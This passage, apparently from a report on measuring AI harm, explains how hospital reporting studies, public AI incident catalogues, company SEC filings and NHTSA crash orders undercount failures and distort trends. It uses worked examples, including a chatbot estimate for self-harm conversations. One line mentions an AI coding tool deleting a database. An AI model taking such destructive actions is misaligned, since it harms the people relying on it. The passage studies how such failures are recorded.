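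The spread between the studies matters as much as the median. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported. To estimate the true number of reactions, a researcher would multiply the reported number by about 17 using the median rate, but by 5.6 or 50 using the rates at either end of this range. Two researchers who each relied on a single study from this range could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of nine.

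### Why staff don't report

In its 2012 study, HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported each missing event. The percentages below are shares of all 293 events, including the 14% that staff did report.

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Staff usually report this kind of event, but didn't this time | 25% |
| No error was apparent | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
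| The event caused little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| The event wasn't on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| The event is common in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared only after the patient had left | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No explanation | 2% |

So administrators thought that staff hadn't recognized most of the missing events as something to report. All the hospitals had a reporting system, and the administrators interviewed said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of their hospitals listed the events that staff had to report. If staff had reported every event of a kind they usually report, the captured share would have risen to 38%. To capture the rest, hospitals would have had to change what staff regarded as harm.

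When staff failed to report the kinds of events they usually report, administrators suspected that they had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would do it. Fear of blame is missing from the table, but this may be because administrators answered the questions, and staff who kept quiet to avoid trouble would probably not have told them. Staff attitudes seem to affect the reporting of adverse drug reactions. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note that their earlier review found a strong link between under-reporting and what health professionals knew and believed.

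Several of these explanations could apply to AI systems. A support worker who sees a chatbot invent product details every day may come to see this as normal and stop recording it. Staff at the hospitals reported only one of 17 events related to catheters, a common source of harm. If people report a failure less often as they get used to it, the recorded count may hardly change while the failure becomes more frequent.

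### Whether severe events are captured better

The hospital studies give evaluators little reason to expect that people who miss minor failures will still report deaths. In HHS OIG's sample, staff reported two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability (11%), which is no better than the overall rate. The unreported deaths included four from excessive bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

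In Classen's study, staff reported two of the 33 events in the three most severe categories (6%) and two of the other 360 (0.6%). Two reports in each group are too few to establish that the reporting rates differ, and staff reported none of the 22 events in the two most severe categories.

The evidence is mixed on whether serious drug reactions are reported more often than others. In the general-practice studies that allowed the comparison, the median unreported share was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, so doctors reported about four times as large a share of the serious reactions. In the hospital studies, the median was still 95% for serious reactions. Hazell and Shakir also looked at 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, where the median was 85%.

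Whether staff report an event seems to depend more on how easily they can recognise it than on how severe it is. In HHS OIG's sample, staff reported all five falls that injured a patient, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. A fall happens at one moment, often in front of someone, and hospitals train staff to report it. Fluid overload is presumably easier to mistake for the patient's illness. The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the reporting rate for fluid overload, and a similar calculation gives a lower bound of about 55% for injurious falls.

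A 2023 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page found that home health agencies, which care for patients in their own homes, failed to report over half of the falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay.

A chatbot's failures probably differ as much in how likely they are to be recorded. If a customer mixes two cleaning products on its advice and collapses, the family can easily see what happened and why. If the chatbot tells someone to halve the dose of a blood-pressure drug and that person has a stroke eight months later, probably nobody will connect the two. The second failure is at least as severe but much less likely to be recorded.

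### When the recorded count changes but the harm doesn't

HHS OIG repeated its study with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and reported the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). Hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events for which they gave answers, or 35%. They had missed 49%, and the office couldn't tell whether they had captured the remaining 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The captured share is therefore between 35% and 51%, so it could be well below the half that the report's title may suggest.

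Together, the two studies show how misleading a trend in recorded incidents can be.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found by reviewers | 302 | 299 |
| Harm events per 100 patients | 39 | 39 |
| Share captured by hospitals | 14% | at least 35% |
| Captured events per 100 patients | 5 | at least 14 |

Reviewers found the same amount of harm both times, but someone who saw only the hospitals' records would have concluded that harm had more than doubled in ten years.

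Part of the increase may come from what each study counted as capture, rather than from staff becoming more willing to report. The later study explicitly counted surveillance systems alongside incident reports, and hospitals had found most of the 94 events by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time. But the effect on the recorded count is the same whether staff report more events or the hospital starts searching for them.

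The earlier argument for comparing recorded rates over time depends on a constant capture probability. In these samples that probability changed by a factor of at least 2.6, which is enough to hide a halving of the true rate or to make an unchanged rate appear to more than double.

### Compulsory reports

Even a legal duty doesn't ensure that hospitals report harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined the same 94 captured events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, and hospitals confirmed reporting five. With so few cases, the true share reported could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Five is a minimum, because OIG counted an event as unreported when a hospital didn't know whether it had filed a report.

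State reporting rules covered eight of the events, and hospitals had reported one. The seven unreported events included two that contributed to a patient's death and two that caused permanent harm. Federal reporting rules covered nine infections, and hospitals had reported four. Hospitals that don't routinely report such infections can lose 1% of their Medicare payments.

Some hospitals had misjudged whether the rules applied. One didn't report a bowel infection because its staff believed the patient already had it on arrival, but the office's physicians concluded that it had developed more than three days later. A company deciding whether its AI system "contributed to" a serious harm must make a similar judgement, often with less evidence and with an incentive to decide that it didn't.

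The 15 events include only those that hospitals had captured, since a hospital can't report what it doesn't know about. In the 2008 sample, HHS OIG started from all 293 harm events. State rules applied to 35 of them, and hospitals had reported three events to the states.

### What the percentages mean for AI systems

Chatbot complaints probably capture an even smaller share of incidents than hospital reports do, so an evaluator can't estimate the true number by dividing a chatbot's incident count by 14% or 6%. Those figures come from hospitals, where trained professionals watch over patients, know what normal recovery looks like and have a duty to record what they see. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 study. The typical witness to a chatbot's failure is a customer at home, who may not know that the answer was wrong and gains little by reporting it.

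Other differences suggest that AI failures are more likely to be captured than medical ones. A chatbot's log can hold every word of a session, while a hospital chart contains only what someone chose to write in it. A company that searches its logs may find failures that no customer noticed, and automatic alarms don't rely on staff who may be tired or afraid of blame. An engineer whose AI coding tool deletes a database will also notice sooner than a patient who receives the wrong dose. The capture probability for AI systems could therefore be well above or below the range found in hospitals.

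The overall reporting rate also depends on the mix of events. Suppose customers report 80% of sudden, obvious failures and 2% of subtle ones. They report 41% of all failures if half are obvious, but only about 10% if one in ten is. An evaluator who measured this rate for one chatbot and applied it to another could be wrong by a factor of four, even if both chatbots' customers were equally willing to complain.

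The medical evidence is most useful for judging assumptions. An evaluator who assumes that customers report half of all dangerous answers should have to explain why customers would report so much more than hospital staff do. The evidence is also a good reason to treat an unmeasured capture probability as very uncertain, because even careful studies of professionals have produced figures from 1% to 35% or more.

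### AI medical devices in the FDA's database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices, including those that contain AI, in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

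HHS OIG's figures don't measure how well device reporting works, because the device rules didn't apply to any of the events in its study of compulsory reports. But device failures can go unreported for similar reasons. Someone in the hospital must notice that something went wrong, suspect the device and tell the manufacturer, which then decides whether the event meets the legal threshold. MAUDE also doesn't record how often doctors use each device, so its data alone can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

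AI adds a difficulty at the second hurdle. Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and alerts a radiologist when it finds any. A patient's bleed goes untreated for six hours, and the hospital reports that the software "failed to alert". The algorithm may have misread a clear scan, the scan may have been too blurred to read, the network may have lost the alert, or the radiologist may have dismissed it. Only the first is an algorithm error, though the second may be a product fault if the software should have rejected a blurred scan.

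To tell these apart, an investigator needs the scan, the software version, the program's output and a record of what the radiologist saw. Incident reports often lack this kind of detail. In its 2012 study, HHS OIG found that hospitals had kept only basic information on 21 of the 40 reported events. The other 19 reports all gave the date, place and type of event, but only ten of them covered contributing factors. These were general hospital reports rather than device reports, but in both cases the person filling in the form can state when and where something happened much more easily than why.

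Errors of omission are also less likely to be reported. When software marks a healthy area as a bleed, the radiologist sees the mistake on the screen, but if both the software and the radiologist miss a real bleed, nobody may learn that the software was wrong. MAUDE may therefore underrepresent missed diagnoses relative to false alarms, although missed diagnoses are usually more dangerous.

### Before and after a device gets AI

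When a manufacturer adds AI to a device already on the market, comparing the number of reports before and after seems a natural test. Suppose a surgical navigation system, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient, had 10 reports in the year before the update and 40 in the year after. Applying the identity for recorded counts to both years gives

**ratio of reports = ratio of use × ratio of true rates × ratio of capture probabilities**

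The ratio of reports is 4. If surgeons used the system twice as often after the update, the other two ratios must multiply to 2. The true failure rate may have doubled, or surgeons may have become twice as likely to report a problem because they were wary of the new software. Chance is a weaker explanation, because if only use had changed, 50 reports would split as unevenly as 10 and 40 about 3% of the time.

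The count does show that if the device's true failure rate stayed the same, the capture probability must have doubled. That is quite possible, since the captured share in the hospital samples rose by more than that. If reports had risen from 10 to 400 while use doubled, the capture probability would have had to rise twentyfold. That would be much harder to believe, and it would be impossible if surgeons had previously reported more than one failure in twenty.

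An investigator can learn more by separating failures that the AI could have caused from those it couldn't. Suppose five of the 10 earlier reports concerned broken cables and five concerned wrong instrument positions. After the update, there are 15 reports of broken cables and 25 of wrong positions. The new software can't break cables, so the threefold rise in those reports probably reflects more use and more reporting. Reports of wrong positions rose fivefold, so they became about 1.7 times as frequent relative to reports of broken cables.

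With such small numbers, that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also assumes that surgeons' willingness to report increased equally for both kinds of failure. News stories about dangerous AI would probably make them more suspicious of a wrong position than of a broken cable, and the software would then look worse than it is. To find out, the investigator would need the system's own logs from a random sample of operations before and after the update.

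## Public catalogues of AI incidents

There is no database like MAUDE for most AI systems, so an evaluator who wants to know how similar systems have failed elsewhere usually turns to a public catalogue built from news reports. Two of the largest are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

### How the two catalogues are built

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports of incidents. Most of these reports are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. A human editor decides whether each report describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope.

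The OECD monitor is mostly automated. A news-intelligence service supplies groups of articles that seem to cover the same event, and large language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or irrelevant.

The two methods produce very different totals. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both catalogues draw on news about the same AI systems, so the way they find and count incidents must account for most of the sixfold difference.

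Both are growing quickly. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to the trade article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, almost as many as the AI Incident Database recorded for the whole year. The AI Incident Database had reached 1,597 records by 27 July 2026, the number in the copy analysed in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026).

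That total doesn't give a rate for 2026, because it covers incidents from every year. Counts for recent periods are also too low, because articles can appear months or years after an event. Mengesha and colleagues' software waits until three months after a period ends to count its incidents.

### What counts as one incident

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the AI Incident Database's short definition of an incident: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The database therefore counts near misses as incidents, and one early entry concerns Uber's automated cars running red lights. The OECD monitor uses "incident" only for events that led to harm, so it would presumably list a car that ran a red light without hitting anyone as a hazard.

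Because an incident only has to be "alleged", editors can create an entry without establishing that the AI system was at fault, or even that the harm took place. An evaluator who needs a count of real failures has to check the evidence behind each entry.

Risks that have not yet led to a specific event go on a separate list of "issues". McGregor and colleagues give the example of research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software. The weakness counts as an issue until somebody exploits it.

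It is often unclear where one incident ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes difficult cases from editing the database, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Nobody can say exactly when it began, and the harm continued long after the accusations because some families lost their children to foster care.

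Repeated failures raise a similar problem. A chatbot with millions of users may give thousands of them the same false answer. The database's editors proposed calling these repeats "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, involve the same system and do similar harm. This keeps the catalogue readable, but it can count a failure as one incident no matter how many times it recurs.

The OECD monitor tends to overcount incidents. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may list a later article about the same event as a new incident. If a newspaper reports a death in March, the family sues in June and a court rules the following year, the monitor could list three incidents for one death. Mengesha and colleagues found that it also sometimes lists trend stories, which discuss many cases together, as incidents.

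*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined both catalogues with a third, the AIAAIC repository, and used language models to merge duplicates and remove OECD reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed earlier in the year.

### Six filters between an event and an entry

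Mengesha and colleagues distinguish six successive filters that an event has to pass to reach a catalogue. They call the fifth "capture", but the table uses "pickup" to avoid confusion with the capture probability, which covers all six. The table follows two of the paper's examples through the filters, with some details added for illustration.

| Filter | A driverless car kills a pedestrian | A credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes |
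|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | There is a body in the street | Each applicant sees only a refusal |
| Attribution: someone recognises that AI was involved | The car had no driver | The refusal letter doesn't mention a model |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | Police and a regulator open files | Nobody compares refusals by postcode |
| Reporting: the record reaches someone who reports it | Reporters cover the investigation | No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist hears of it |
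| Pickup: the catalogue finds the report | Many English-language outlets carry the story | A local article in another language may go unnoticed |
| Scope: the report fits the catalogue's definition | It describes a specific event with a victim | It may describe a general pattern without a specific event |

The collision passes every filter. The credit model may have harmed thousands of people, but it probably fails the first or second filter, and the bank may eventually replace it without anyone having identified the problem.

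Losses at the six filters multiply. If an event has a 90% chance of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones, its capture probability is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If the chance at each filter is 50%, the capture probability is below 2%. A moderate difference in how visible two kinds of harm are at each stage can therefore produce a very large difference in how often they appear in the catalogue.

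Some filters are also easier to improve than others. A catalogue's editors can improve the fifth filter by translating more foreign articles, but they can do little about a bank that never tells applicants that software rejected them.

### How counts follow attention and effort

The count can change when more or fewer people write about AI failures or submit articles. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 (84%), or about 40 each. Most contributors said they submit articles they happen to come across, although some run keyword searches or set up alerts. If a few of the most active contributors stopped submitting, the count could fall without any change in AI systems.

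*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing effects of media coverage on the number of incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database. When public interest in AI grows, journalists report more incidents, so the count rises along with use even if the systems are no more dangerous. As AI becomes routine, each incident gets less coverage and more go unrecorded. The paper suggests that the second effect is much stronger, but presents this only as a suspicion.

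The second effect resembles one in hospitals, where staff stopped seeing common harms as worth reporting. Newspapers may not cover the fiftieth lawsuit over a chatbot's advice, even though the first made national news.

News coverage also determines which kinds of harm appear in the catalogues. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children from the same three catalogues that Allmendinger and colleagues used. Every incident reached the catalogues through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account. Such catalogues tend to miss slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produces a single event that someone could report.

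The 55% rise in incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database between 2024 and 2025 is too large to be chance, but much of it may reflect wider use of AI. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025, from 300 million to about 850 million.

### Self-harm conversations, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate growth in the use of AI systems from changes in how often they fail. Their method starts from the standard question introduced earlier, which they call a monitoring question. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how much each grew.

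A problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both growing, and "mitigating" if exposure is growing but harm per exposure is falling. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is growing, and "receding" if both are falling. If the analyst can't establish either trend, the problem is "unclassifiable".

Their main example, the self-harm case mentioned earlier, counts conversations with US users in which the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

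They first searched the catalogues. A language model found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, compared with the two suicides already mentioned for 2024. The 12 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three articles that each described many cases.

The search of the OECD monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

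They then estimated the number of conversations from published figures on ChatGPT:

1. They took the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% of them were in the United States.
2. They scaled this up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to such services, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
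3. They multiplied by 0.15%, the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI. This gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
4. They multiplied by the share of undesired answers. From OpenAI's comparisons of its models, they estimated this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

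Adding up the months gave the yearly totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Undesired conversations (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
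| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

The rate of undesired conversations fell by about 44%. (The paper prints the division as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its answer is nearly right.) Someone who saw only the catalogue matches would have concluded that the problem had become six to ten times worse.

The catalogues also missed nearly all undesired conversations. They recorded six individual cases for 2025 out of an estimated 4 million, or about one in 670,000. A bad answer usually reaches the news only if somebody dies or is injured and the family finds the conversation, so the catalogues in effect count publicised tragedies rather than the answers that monitoring is concerned with.

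There are too few cases to tell whether the capture probability also rose. Matches rose sixfold, but individual cases rose only from two to six. If the capture probability had stayed constant and the estimates are right, two or fewer of the eight cases would come from 2024 more than a third of the time.

### What the estimate assumes

Each step of the estimate rests on a simplification:

- OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the calculation applies it to every week since January 2024.
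- Users of other chatbots are assumed to seek help as often as ChatGPT's users, and those chatbots to answer as well or as badly.
- The calculation ignores age, although most of the publicised suicides involved teenagers, who are heavy users of chatbots that play a character.
- A person who has several relevant conversations in a week counts once, while a conversation that continues into a second week may count twice.
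- The shares of undesired answers come from tests on "challenging" conversations about self-harm and suicide, and the calculation applies them to all relevant conversations.

The last assumption probably inflates the totals. If ordinary conversations are easier to handle than the ones OpenAI chose for its tests, the share of bad answers was below 60% and the total for 2024 was below 2.4 million.

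The fall in the rate is more reliable than the totals because errors in the number of users or in the 0.15% affect harm and exposure alike, so they largely cancel when one is divided by the other. The fall therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's account of how its own models improved. If every other chatbot, with about a third of the market, had stayed at 60% throughout 2025, the overall rate would still have fallen to a little over 40%. The conclusion would be doubtful if OpenAI's tests exaggerated the improvement, and outsiders can't check that from the published figures.

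Yearly totals also hide an estimated fall in mishandled chatbot conversations in the second half of 2025. On the paper's assumptions, chatbots mishandled about 31,000 conversations a week in January 2024. If use grew steadily, the number rose to roughly 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December, when use was seven times as high as at the start. The yearly total still rose by two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such changes within a period.

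### Where the 58.6% comes from

Mengesha and colleagues expressed their uncertainty by attaching an error factor to each estimate. A factor of two means they are 95% sure the true value lies between half and double the estimate. They used a factor of two for both harm figures and 1.5 for both exposure figures. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

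The 58.6% is a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that the failure rate fell. The formulas in the paper's appendix imply that harm per conversation fell in about 82% of draws, rose in about 14%, and changed too little to count as either in the rest. To adjust for conflicting evidence, the method subtracts 14 from 82, treats the remaining 68% or so as the share it can classify, and divides this between mitigating and escalating in the original proportions.

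The weights also depend on error factors that the researchers chose by judgement. Using a factor of four instead of two for the harm figures would lower the weight on mitigating to about 31%. But the method also makes the trend look less certain than it is, because it draws the errors for each figure independently, when many of them would affect harm and exposure together and cancel. An evaluator should therefore treat 58.6% as a sign of moderate confidence and examine the assumptions behind it.

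### Evidence tiers and when to abstain

The method ranks evidence in four tiers. In the first, the analyst reads the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. In the second, no single source is complete, so the analyst combines several partial ones, as in the self-harm case. In the third, there is too little public data to do this, so experts give a plausible range. In the fourth, the analyst abstains from giving a figure.

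Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the experts can't agree, or when their highest plausible number is more than a hundred times their lowest. The analyst should instead report that the evidence can't support an estimate. The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines the confidence in the result.

Under a separate rule in the paper, an analyst should not infer a trend from a catalogue alone if either period has fewer than three entries that fully match the question. The self-harm search found only two such entries for 2024, so under this rule the AI Incident Database gives no trend. The paper still cites the catalogue figures as pointing in the same direction as its estimate, which gives them more weight than the rule allows.

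Two of the paper's other cases remain unclassified. In the first, US police wrongly arrested people whom facial-recognition software had misidentified. The AI Incident Database had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but the 2024 entries described between 15 and 71 arrests. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by April 2023. State and local police make most such searches, and nobody has a full count of theirs. The number of wrongful arrests could be almost anywhere from a handful to thousands a year.

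The second case concerns investment scams that use AI-generated video, images or voices. The FBI's complaint centre received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation, which would mean about 20 times as many victims as complaints. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many scams were attempted, because people seldom report one that didn't fool them. Without that number, it is impossible to say whether each attempt has become more dangerous.

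An evaluator can use such a result to identify the missing measurement and to avoid treating the rise in AI Incident Database entries for these scams, from 13 to 21, as a trend.

### Tracing incidents into company filings

Companies' own reports could in principle fill some of the gaps. Firms listed on US stock exchanges must disclose significant risks and events to investors in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Chincholikar and Chawla checked how many catalogued incidents appeared in these filings.

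Researchers began with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026 and could link 307 of them to a US company that files regular reports with the SEC. These 307 incidents involved only 21 companies, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three quarters of them. For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months.

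| Most specific thing in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194. The boundary between the first two rows is uncertain because a second coder put all three legal cases in other categories.

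The search may have missed some disclosures. To test this, the researchers read all the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents where they had found nothing specific. They found no overlooked disclosures, which puts the 95% upper bound on the share of such incidents with a missed disclosure at about 7%. At that rate, about 20 more incidents would have appeared in filings, and the total would still be just under one in ten.

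The incidents that companies did disclose had usually cost them money or led to legal action. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with Cruise, its automated-taxi subsidiary. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors or the 70 involving misinformation or harmful content led to a specific disclosure.

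Allmendinger and colleagues applied a looser test to a larger sample. For 1,901 of their 9,001 incidents, they checked whether the company's filings mentioned the same type of risk, either before the incident or in the next filing. For half of these incidents, the filings did not mention it at either time. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false output or security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%, which is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's figure.

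The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but companies seldom add details about what happened. Only 23 incidents led a company to revise its description of the risk to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Readers cannot tell from a generic warning such as "our chatbots may produce inaccurate information" how often a company's chatbots have failed.

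Neither study shows that companies broke the law. US rules require disclosure of what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single bad chatbot answer makes no difference to Alphabet's value. Many incidents were also already public. The mismatch does mean that an evaluator can't use these filings as a second incident list. The filings favour failures that cost the company money and the catalogues favour newsworthy ones, so a failure that harms a customer but is neither costly to the company nor newsworthy is likely to be missing from both.

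An evaluator also can't use these results to estimate how many incidents the catalogues miss. Capture–recapture needs two independently compiled lists, but these studies only looked for catalogued incidents in filings. They didn't look for disclosed incidents that the catalogues lacked. Many developers also don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in Allmendinger and colleagues' matched sample except Alphabet.

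### What a catalogue can establish

A single well-documented entry proves that a type of failure can happen outside the laboratory. If a catalogue describes a chatbot that gave a customer a dangerous cleaning recipe, the developer of a similar chatbot should test for the same failure. This holds however rare the failure is and however low the capture probability. McGregor and colleagues hoped to extend this use by collecting variants, so that developers could test new systems against large sets of inputs that had already caused harm.

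Entries are less useful for learning why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that catalogues based on news reports mostly hold high-level information. One entry about a chatbot that insulted minority groups gives the cause as "distributional bias", which doesn't tell an engineer what to fix. The developer may have the logs needed to diagnose the failure, but outsiders rarely see them.

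Mengesha and colleagues argue that a catalogue's count is a lower bound on the number of failures even if it includes some incidents twice, because it misses many more. This is reasonable for chatbot conversations, where missing cases far outnumber duplicates. It is riskier for deaths caused by driverless cars, since nearly all of them make the news and several entries may describe the same crash. The 77 OECD matches that were reduced to three individual cases are a good reason to remove duplicates before treating a count as a lower bound.

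General articles can also inflate a lower bound. For 2025, the language model estimated that the 12 self-harm entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one of which was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Many of those users may have received a good answer. Without the general articles and the safety tests, the lower bound is six.

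Such a bound may be correct but too low to be of much use. Six cases in 12 million relevant conversations is a rate of 0.5 per million, while the estimate built from OpenAI's figures is about 330,000 per million. In Mengesha and colleagues' model, the catalogue count only rules out harm estimates below it, so it has almost no effect unless it is close to the estimate.

The absence of an entry means even less. The company behind the cleaning-products chatbot couldn't show that its product is safe by searching both catalogues and finding nothing about it. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the company has no reason to think that a dangerous answer would have passed all six filters. The search would also find nothing if a customer had followed the chatbot's dangerous advice, felt ill for an evening and blamed the fumes on poor ventilation.

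## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Companies in the United States must report many automated vehicle crashes to a regulator, whereas a news-based catalogue depends on someone choosing to publicise a failure. Evaluators therefore have a much better count of these crashes than of chatbot failures, but the count still depends on what each company learns about its vehicles and usually comes without the number of miles driven.

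### Who reports, and when

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order applies to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, but not to private owners or independent dealers. It covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, as in a driverless taxi. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout.

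NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) currently requires a company to report a crash on a public road if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the outcome met the order's severity thresholds.

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
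| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice" of the crash. A signal from the car, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. Companies that report late or untruthfully risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

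The duty to report a crash depends on whether the automated system was on, regardless of what caused the crash. Car companies therefore don't have to decide whether the system was at fault, a judgement hospitals often got wrong or avoided, and they can't leave out a crash by blaming the other driver.

### The June 2025 amendment

The current thresholds took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report almost any contact involving an automated driving system. One report described a vehicle that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. According to the Department of Transportation, companies also no longer have to report crashes involving Level 2 systems in which a vehicle needed towing.

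The amendment also ended most duplicate reports. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had both reported every Cruise crash, and Waymo's contractor Transdev had duplicated Waymo's reports on vehicles with a test driver. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 described 977 separate incidents.

Together, these changes can suddenly make a fleet look much safer. Suppose an operator's test vehicles have 20 crashes a month, and in 12 of them another car bumps the vehicle and causes a few hundred dollars of damage. Under the old rules, the operator and its contractor would each report all 20, producing 40 records. Under the new rules, one of them would report the remaining eight. The number of records falls by 80%, although the vehicles drive exactly as before.

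To compare the two periods, an evaluator has to remove duplicates and count only crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those in which an airbag deployed. This leaves fewer crashes, so the bounds on the rate are wider.

### What companies don't know

NHTSA publishes the data on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which lists several reasons not to rank companies by their number of reports. The main one is that vehicles differ in telemetry, the data they send back to their makers. Automated driving systems have many sensors and usually record a crash in detail. Level 2 cars vary much more, and most belong to private owners. If such a car sends nothing, its maker may learn of a crash only from the owner, who may not mention that the assistance system was on.

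If two carmakers' assistance systems are each involved in 100 reportable crashes a year, a carmaker that receives data from nearly every car might learn of 90, while one that relies on complaints and lawsuits might learn of 20. Both would obey the order by reporting every crash they know of, but the first would appear to have 4.5 times as many. A regulator that punished high counts would give carmakers a reason to collect less data.

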